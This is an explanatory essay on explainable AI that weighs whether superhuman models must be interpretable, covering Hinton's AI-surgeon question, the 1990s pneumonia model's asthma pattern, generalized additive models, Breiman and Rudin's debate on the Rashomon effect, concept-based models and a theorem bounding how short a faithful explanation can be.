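# Whether an AI that outperforms experts can be understood, and whether it should have to be

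## What it means to explain an AI's decision, and why better performance might cost understanding

Explainable AI is a branch of research that looks for ways to tell people why an AI system produced its output. It is needed because of how engineers build these systems. To build one that detects tumours, for example, they collect thousands of labelled scans instead of writing rules for telling a tumour from healthy tissue. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a program (its parameters) until the program's outputs match the labels. The finished program, or model, may have millions or billions of parameters, and a doctor cannot tell from reading them why it classified one scan as cancer and not another. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

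A hospital can choose not to use a black box that does worse than a good doctor. The choice is harder when the system is superhuman, meaning that it does a given task better than the best human experts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (the kind of model behind most current AI), described roughly such a case on Twitter on 20 February 2020. A cancer patient has to choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that cannot explain how it works. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" Hinton asked. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, quotes the post, and *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, an article from the University of Chile, gives the same date and figures. Hinton did not say that the human surgeon can explain anything, but the choice is only hard if the human can.

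The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that the 10% whom the machine fails may not be a random tenth. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI surgeon cures 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and 70% of the rest. Its overall rate is still 90% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%), but a patient in the smaller group would do better with a human who cures 80% of patients in both groups. Outcome records split by group would reveal this without any look inside the machine, but only after enough operations had failed. The human rate of 80% is also an average across many surgical teams. The essay points out that some of these teams may cure more than 90%, in which case the machine is not strictly superhuman.

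When researchers asked members of the public something close to Hinton's question, most chose accuracy over explanation, at least in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who heard expert witnesses over five days. The jurors chose between a system that explained itself fully but performed worse than human experts, one that matched experts and explained itself partly, and one that beat experts but gave no explanation. The unexplained system was chosen by 86% for diagnosing strokes and 92% for matching kidneys to recipients, but by only 25% for hiring and 22% for criminal justice. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants.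 People cared most about understanding an AI when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, yet in those same conditions theyPrioritized accuracy when they could not have both. That is harder to reconcile with the juries' choices on hiring and criminal justice. Public opinion therefore settles little, except that what people want from an explanation depends on what the decision is about.

### Terms

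An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how it reaches each output. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, gives an example in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI. Doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke with an equation that only multiplies and adds values for age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and a few other factors.

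For a black box, researchers must rely on a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the common types. Many are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the output. SHAP, for example, divides up the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 25%, SHAP might assign 9 points to age, 8 to blood pressure and minus 2 to not smoking, which add up to the 15-point difference. For images, researchers usually show the scores as colour over the regions that mattered most, in a heat map or saliency map. Language models offer something that looks quite different, a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before its answer.

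A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Either kind is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computed, and an explanation can be persuasive but barely faithful. Faithfulness matters most when a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. If one hospital treats sicker patients and prints its own label on every X-ray, a model can score well by detecting the label. An unfaithful explanation might highlight the lungs, leaving a doctor unaware that the model relied on the label.

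Performance in medical AI is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose stated risks are all double what they should be can still have an AUROC of 1.

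### Three things to explain, and four reasons to want it

"Why did the AI say that?" can be a question about the world, about the model or about the decision. Shah describes a model that predicted which hospital patients were about to die. One of its strongest signals was a visit from a priest. The visit correctly explains the model's prediction, since it raised the predicted risk, but it doesn't explain why patients die, because it doesn't cause their deaths. Staff didn't need either explanation to decide to call the family when the score was high. In Shah's view, they only had to know that the model had been right in nine of its last ten such predictions. A clinician who saw the priest's visit listed as a reason might well have stopped trusting an accurate tool.

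In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction between understanding how a model reaches its output and connecting what it has learned to existing knowledge of physics. They hold that someone has to understand how at least part of the model works before anyone can say what that part means physically.

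Which of these explanations a person needs depends on what they want it for. People who want to catch errors need a faithful explanation of the model. A hospital that suspects the model is using a shortcut needs a global explanation, because a shortcut spoils its results for a whole class of cases. It hardly matters whether patients could follow that explanation. A doctor with a single doubtful scan needs a local explanation that looks different when the model is wrong. Even seeing the model's full calculation may not give the doctor a sign of the error. Shah cites experiments at Microsoft Research in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the model's calculation were more likely to follow its bad estimate than people who saw only the estimate. In this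 case, a perfectly faithful explanation increased over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

Justifying a decision to a patient is different from explaining how a model reached its output. Hatherley and colleagues report the critics' point that such an explanation does not show that anyone ought to accept the output. They answer that doctors can combine it with evidence about how reliable the system is, who designed it and what its makers did to avoid bias. Sometimes the patient's question isn't about the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers disputes over withdrawing treatment, where families often fight because nobody has told them whether treatment is ending because it would not work or because the hospital is rationing it. They could not learn this from a list of feature scores. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that a human brain is a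 black box too, but a patient can question a doctor to learn about the parts of the decision that matter to them.

To assign responsibility for an accident, an investigator needs to know who did what and what they could have foreseen. *Clinical Desire for an Artificial Intelligence–Based Surgical Assistant System* notes that the surgeon steers today's surgical robots and so carries most of the responsibility. An autonomous system would unsettle that arrangement. If one made a movement that killed a patient, a local explanation of that movement would help an inquiry. But it would not show whether the manufacturer had tested the system on such patients or whether the hospital had ignored a warning, because those facts are in documents and people's memories rather than the system's parameters.

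The last purpose is to learn something new, and it is the only one that requires an explanation of the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes the most ambitious version. Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, hoped that people might use a model as a microscope. They would train it on data, then examine its insides to extract what it had learned, without ever letting it act. They would extract concepts, which are units of knowledge that researchers can locate inside a model and use to solve a task. One tool for finding concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. A feature found this way is still only a fact about the model, and somebody has to check that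 it holds for patients, or for chess, before it counts as knowledge.

### Why better systems might be harder to explain

An intensive-care physician in *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study across 24 countries, expected that the more powerful AI becomes, the less anyone will understand its conclusions, and counted this among its main benefits. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the idea more carefully in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In their version, improving a model's performance on some real-world tasks necessarily makes it less explainable, and the reverse. This applies only to some tasks, but it is a strong claim about them. It requires that no readable model could do as well as the best opaque one, not just that the best model today happens to be opaque.

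One argument for this is that some tasks may need more detail than a person can hold in mind. Hatherley and colleagues attribute part of the opacity of black boxes to their size, since they have more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. But a huge network may compute something simple, so the argument holds only if the task itself is intricate. Thirty yes-or-no findings about a patient form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If a good diagnosis depends on many of these combinations, each adding a little, then any explanation short enough to keep in mind leaves out some that mattered. The evidence that such tasks exist is mainly historical. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language processing, without adequate results, and that large networks that found their own features then did far better. Those decades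 of failure should lower our confidence that a simple solution exists, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

The argument also relies on "understand" meaning that one person can grasp the whole system. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks people could in principle translate a neural network into faithful, readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Programmers collectively understand software of that size, a piece at a time. That might be enough for auditing a model, but it would be little help to a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

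A model might also be hard to understand because it relies on something experts have no word for, even if that is a single number that is easy to hold in mind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that humans and machines do not necessarily share concepts. It contrasts this with the hypothesis that all sufficiently large networks converge on the same concepts, in which case the mismatch should shrink as models grow.

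Olah's conjecture falls between these two. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks readability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as a linear equation, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and contain confused versions instead. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and closer to human ones, so the models get easier to read again. Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and readability falls. Hubinger warned that this was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description".

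The evidence covers only the curve's rise towards human-level performance. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older, weaker AlexNet. There were no measurements of the fall beyond human level. Olah was asked where AlphaGo Zero would sit on the curve. This program taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player. He offered what he called "wild speculation" that it must have abstractions human players lack, and hoped people could still grasp them with more and more effort. That is a milder prediction than "alien" suggests. Hubinger was even more hopeful and guessed that interpretability might fall only when an unaided human has to interpret the model.

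Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later on the same forum, doubted even the rising part. He argued that the classifiers appear to use near-human concepts, but that nobody had shown how the networks build them, and that pictures generated to activate a single artificial neuron as strongly as possible are often unrecognizable. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. People easily understand one another's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists cannot identify those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

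The remaining argument starts from human knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose first example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small details to attend to the whole they make up, and cannot do that while attending to the details themselves. A batsman who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms, but students learn to recognise a disease only at the bedside. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* records a simpler example from Hinton, who wrote a "2" on a sheet of paper, asked what makes it a two, and said he could produce twos with none of the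 features people name.

Polanyi also cites an experiment suggesting that experts' stated reasons can be wrong even when their skill is real. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned to expect a shock after those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones.

Polanyi's reason why people know more than they can tell doesn't easily carry over to machines, so it doesn't follow that a more skilled machine will have more that it cannot tell. His reason concerns what a person can attend to while performing, but an engineer can stop a network at any step, record every number in it, change one and run it again, which no one can do to a surgeon. Still, great skill does not guarantee that a person or a machine can explain that skill accurately. This also makes it odd to demand from a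 machine an explanation that human experts cannot give.

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be recovered. In the shock experiments, people who identified the right syllables could then avoid them on purpose. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 320 exchanges in which a pupil had made a maths mistake, along with the replies of novice and expert tutors, and had it write down the experts' method. They then gave untrained people either this guidance, a framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, or no guidance. On a ten-point scale, the replies of people without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts' own. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview-based framework and indistinguishable from zero with the model's guidance. A language model scored the replies, and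 the advantage over the interview-based framework came from warmer replies, with no clear difference in how useful they were. Still, the model described some of what the expert tutors did but had not managed to put into words.

### The case that performance need not cost understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of the idea of a trade-off, holds that for most high-stakes tasks some simple model does about as well as any black box. Others accept large networks and try to make them readable from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a layer of labelled concepts into language models during training, so that the contribution of each concept to an output is an exact sum. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance was small and did not grow, while by their measures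 the models became easier to read. This is the rising part of Olah's curve, now supported by much better data. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar models built with 2 to 16 times more computing power. However, it is not superhuman, and its 33,000 labelled concepts come from documents that people wrote. The experiment shows that a capable model can do much of its work with human concepts, but it can't show what happens when the best answer can't be expressed in those concepts.

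People can also extend the vocabulary. Filan noted in the same review that Go players changed their judgement of standard corner openings after studying how the new programs played, but that to his knowledge nobody had yet learned anything about Go from looking inside one. The players learned from the moves, much as Polanyi's medical students learn at the bedside. Crook and colleagues think the trade-off holds only in some settings. They expect it where the raw inputs are pixels or fragments of text, which mean nothing individually, and where people have failed to design good features by hand. A simple model has its best chance of performing well when the inputs already have names, such as a patient's age, temperature and medical history.

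## A pneumonia model that could be read, and what reading it revealed

Most of the inputs in pneumonia patients' hospital records already have names. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that used such records to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

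The reason was a rule that another program had found. This program wrote its model as a list of if-then rules, which made it less accurate than the networks but easy to read. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

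The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5%. If the hospital then sends these patients home because their risk looks low, 25% of them will die. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would call this a gap between observational accuracy, which is how well a model predicts under the conditions its data came from, and interventional accuracy, which is how well it predicts after someone changes those conditions. An AUROC computed on held-out patients from the same hospitals measures only observational accuracy. Those patients got the same intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective should score better for it, and a higher AUROC would not have revealed the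 danger.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have fixed that, for example by retraining them without the asthma input, but it worried that it had no way to find out what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that learned to send pregnant women with pneumonia home because they, too, had received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team only had to change one weight to correct it.

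### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died, and described each with 46 inputs such as age, breathing rate and blood test results.

A fixed weight forces every extra year of age to add the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, which can be flat in one place and steep in another. To make a prediction, the model reads the patient's score off each curve, adds the scores to a baseline and converts the total into a probability:

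log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is the baseline, and f₁ is the curve for the first input, x₁. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%, close to the average in these records. Each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

A hypothetical patient is a 78-year-old man (+0.3) who breathes 36 times a minute (+0.6) and has a temperature of 38°C (−0.1) and a history of asthma (−0.5). If his other scores are all zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −1.9, which gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or about 13%. A hospital that admits everyone above 15% would send him home.

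A doctor who checks the model looks through its graphs one at a time. The asthma graph has only two values, "no" and "yes", and "yes" is lower, so the problem is hard to miss. If the doctor deletes the term, the man's total rises to −1.4 and his risk to 20%. If the doctor redraws it so that asthma adds 0.5, the total is −0.9 and the risk 29%. Either way, the hospital now admits him. No other curve changes. Because each curve averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

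The records are little help in choosing the new value because few of the asthmatic patients in them went without intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing GAMs, removes the asthma effect and calls this a conservative edit, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input for the treatment that patients received and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. To use that model at admission, a hospital would have to request a prediction for the patient without intensive care. Simply removing asthma from the data and retraining might not be safe, because wheezing is also among the 46 inputs and its curve could absorb part of the same effect.

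Caruana and colleagues also trained a version with terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One heat map showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, whereas the risk rose with age among patients without cancer. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot express this.

### What else the graphs showed

The 1990s team had been right to worry about other patterns. In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it.

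Some graphs showed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently coded these rates as zero, meaning normal. The age curve was flat up to 50, climbed steeply from 66 to 90, and had small jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump. The second might be there because doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

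The curve also dropped for patients over 100. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that black-box models trained on the same data, a random forest and XGBoost, also contain this pattern, but that it is harder to detect in them. Both models combine many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

A graph shows exactly how the model uses an input, but not what makes patients die. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves, so another equally good model might have no jump at 86. The asthma finding is better supported, because it appeared in the rule learner, the logistic regression and the GAM, and the hospitals' practice explains it.

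### Whether readability cost accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the GAMs with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUROCs on patients held out of training:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
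| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairs did best on pneumonia and matched the boosted trees on readmission. The 1990s neural networks are missing from the table, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUROC on the pneumonia dataset, which would put them at roughly 0.86. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, also reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of those networks. So the team gave up about 0.02 of AUROC in the 1990s to use a model it could read, but by 2015 it would not have had to give up any.

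Part of the improvement came from the shape of the curves. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM with pairs those bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

These scores are for the model before anyone edited it. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower its AUROC on the old records, even though it makes the model safer to use. The pneumonia study also didn't compare the models with doctors, so we can't tell from it whether any of them was superhuman.

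The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so it is much harder to read as a whole. A doctor can still sort the terms for one patient by how much each adds to the risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the term that added most was a history of 40 hospital stays. Sorting explains one patient's prediction well, but hardly anyone will look through 4,000 graphs, and a pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed.

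### Breiman's argument and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." His main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests, a method he had developed in which 50 or 100 randomly varied trees vote on each case. The forests made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, and from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

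In the same paper, Breiman observed that many different equations can fit the same data about equally well, a point Cynthia Rudin later used against him. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the best one's error. Each implies a different answer about which variables matter. Breiman was warning statisticians against drawing conclusions about nature from one equation that fits well.

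Rudin (2025) argues more hopefully, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, that if a great many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple enough to read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise by defining the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest in the class. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple ones were a random sample, the chance that none of them was good would be about 0.99^526, or 0.5%.

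Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. For some tasks, all the simple models might be bad. Their more realistic result therefore also assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that the measure of error changes smoothly, so that models close to each other have similar errors. A large enough set of good models must then include a simple one. "Simple" here means that the model belongs to a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that a doctor could follow it.

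Rudin thinks the set is large when outcomes are noisy, meaning two patients with identical records can fare differently. No model can predict that difference, and a complex model that fits it in the training data will do worse on new patients. Analysts then have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Whether a photograph contains a chair, on the other hand, involves no chance, so extra complexity can keep improving accuracy. Breiman's results fit this fairly well, since the gap between forests and single trees was 1.1 percentage points on diabetes and 10.9 on digits. Rudin also objects that Breiman built his single trees by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree. He may have been comparing forests with needlessly poor trees.

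The theorem's condition concerns errors on unseen data, so no one can check it directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if several very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the set of good models is probably large. The pneumonia data pass this test, since all five methods in the table above are within 0.015 of one another.

There was practical evidence for Rudin's side even in 2001. Rudin quotes a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac. Hoadley's readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and none of his attempts to make the scorecard more complex helped. Breiman considered this an exception. Rudin had a similar experience from 2007 onwards, when her team was predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better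 than logistic regression, and because power engineers could read the simple models, they could point out problems in the data.

### Comparisons on tables of measurements

Larger comparisons are needed to tell whether Hoadley's result is the exception or the norm. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison by Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. That is impressive, but the remaining gap could matter a great deal in a hospital.

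*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested nine readable methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 216 real datasets. For quantities, boosted GAMs (a modern form of the pneumonia model) and a method that searches for a short formula did best, and linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods' results mostly overlapped, with boosted GAMs slightly ahead. The study included no deep networks or forests, so it shows how much the choice of readable model matters but not how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring one. Billa and colleagues say a narrower study of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues (2025) provides strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

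Koike (2026), in *BAM*, did include black boxes. The table gives results for linear models, boosted GAMs with and without pairs, and whichever of XGBoost and a five-layer neural network did better. The figures for the first three tasks are the typical size of the error, so lower is better, and those for the last three are AUROCs.

| Task | Linear | GAM | GAM with pairs | Better black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
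| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Survival on the Titanic | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

On four of the six tasks, the GAM with pairs did at least as well as the better black box. Its error was about 5% higher on wine and 22% higher on bicycle rentals. Koike attributes the large differences between models on the bicycle data to strong interactions between inputs. The hour of the day presumably affects rentals differently on workdays and at weekends, and perhaps differently in the rain too. Pairs capture some of these interactions, but not those among three or more inputs. Koike did not tune the black boxes, so careful tuning might widen these gaps or open new ones.

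Koike also doubts that boosted GAMs are readable, because their curves can be so jagged that nobody can compare them with existing knowledge. Koike's alternative adds up 15 smooth hills or valleys, each over at most two inputs. It is easier to inspect, but its error was 27% higher than that of the boosted GAM with pairwise terms on house prices and 34% higher on bicycle rentals. Caruana and colleagues similarly found in 2015 that a GAM with smoother curves was only about as accurate as logistic regression. So although a GAM may be as accurate as a black box, making it easier to read can still make it less accurate.

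It is also unclear how much a readable model helps people. In a 2022 study using two real public-policy problems, researchers tested whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important input. They found that black boxes could be as explainable as simple models by these measures, and that people sometimes did worse when given more information about a model.

### The cost of building a readable model

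Finding the best small model can take more computing than training a large one. Semenova and colleagues note that the search for an optimal short rule list or decision tree can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Rudin reports that current programs find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. But Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for compact models took significantly longer to train, and called this an "interpretability tax". The GAM for readmissions took two to three days on ten computers. A hospital does this computing once per model, which seems a modest burden if the alternative is missing something like the asthma pattern.

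The human work is harder to shrink. Somebody has to choose inputs that mean something, read the graphs and decide which patterns to correct.

### Images, sound and text

A GAM with one curve per pixel would be nearly useless for recognising a handwritten digit, because moving the digit slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the answer. The digit's identity depends on how large numbers of pixels combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds GAMs competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but expects them to do worse where the answer depends mostly on combinations of many inputs. Rudin agrees with Crook and colleagues that very complex networks dominate in vision and language. Medical images are a mixed case. Survival is a noisy outcome even when the input is a scan, so there may be many equally good models, but a model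 that reads individual pixels probably isn't close to any of them. Deep models also outperform simple ones on retinal photographs.

Researchers have tried to get around this by making only part of a network readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes image networks that work by comparing images with known cases and were as accurate as unrestricted ones. A person can check the comparison, although a network still determines what counts as similar.

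*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews models that take another route. A network first scores the image for concepts that people have named, and a second step predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be narrowed joint space and bony growths, and the answer might be a severity grade. The model is trained to predict both the concepts and the grade. A doctor who sees a wrong concept score can correct it, and the grade changes accordingly. However, experts have to label every concept on the training images.

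The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy, because a model that keeps strictly to the list of concepts has to ignore anything else the grade depends on. In practice, networks often encode that other information in the concept scores. A network might raise its joint-space score for X-rays of older patients, whatever their joints look like, because that helps it predict the grade. Sinha and Zhang call this concept leakage, and it makes the scores a doctor would check an unfaithful explanation of the grade. In one experiment they review, researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and models still gave scores for it.

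Some proposed repairs add unlabelled concepts, or a side channel that passes information from the image directly to the final step. The named concepts then no longer have to carry hidden information, but part of the prediction comes from numbers with no agreed meaning, so the doctor cannot interpret that part.

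## A theorem on how short a complete explanation can be

A concept model with a side channel leaves part of each prediction unexplained, and it is natural to hope that a better method would leave nothing out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that for some tasks no method can do this and stay short. By their theorem, these four conditions cannot all hold:

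- The task is complex.
- The AI does it well.
- The explanation is short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a reader could work out the AI's whole behaviour from it.

The theorem covers formulas, decision trees, essays and anything else someone could write down as an explanation. It also covers any AI that runs on a computer, including language models, whose answers are partly random.

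A result this general needs exact definitions, which are rare in the field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, and only 11% formally defined the goal. Suzuki and Wang don't define "understandable" either. They use "short" in its place. Nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read, so if no short explanation exists, no understandable one does.

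### Complexity, surprise and faithfulness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is very small. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Switching to another programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

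The theorem uses a conditional version, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y from the input x. If x is a set of medical records and y is the list of correct diagnoses, C(y | x) is small when a simple rule is enough to get the diagnoses from the records.

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by log perplexity, which is the AI's surprise at the right answer. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of Q(y | x), its surprise is −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, so a probability of 1/2 means 1 bit, 1/8 means 3 bits, and 99% means about 0.01 bits. Unlike the AUROC, this measure penalises misstated probabilities.

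An explanation is completely faithful if a program called the interpreter can use it to calculate the probability that the AI gives to any answer, as precisely as anyone likes. Someone has to choose the interpreter before seeing the AI. Requiring only that each AI have its own explanation would be too weak, because one could then number all possible AIs and offer "number 4,812" as a complete explanation. The definition covers only the AI's outputs, but Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the network's internal numbers as outputs, so that the explanation has to reproduce those too.

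### The inequality and its proof

For an explanation ℓ bits long, the theorem is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] − k

E is the average over cases, and k is a constant that is the same for every AI and task. The AI's average surprise, plus the length of the explanation, plus a small logarithmic term, is at least the average complexity of the right answer, up to a constant. So when the answers are complex, either the AI's average surprise is high or the explanation is long.

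The proof uses the explanation to compress the answers. Suppose a laboratory and a clinic both have the records x, and the laboratory wants to send the clinic the right answer y in as few bits as possible. The laboratory first sends the explanation, which the clinic's computer can use to calculate the probability of every possible answer. This takes ℓ bits, plus roughly 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) bits to mark where the explanation ends.

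The laboratory then sends a code for the answer itself. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding places the possible answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. It labels each stretch with a binary fraction that lies inside it. Narrower stretches need more digits, so the code takes at most −log₂ Q(y | x) + 4 bits. The clinic uses the probabilities to rebuild the line and finds the answer whose stretch contains the fraction.

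This message and the fixed decoding software together form a program that produces y from x. No such program can be shorter than C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest one. Averaging over cases gives the inequality, with k accounting for the length of the software.

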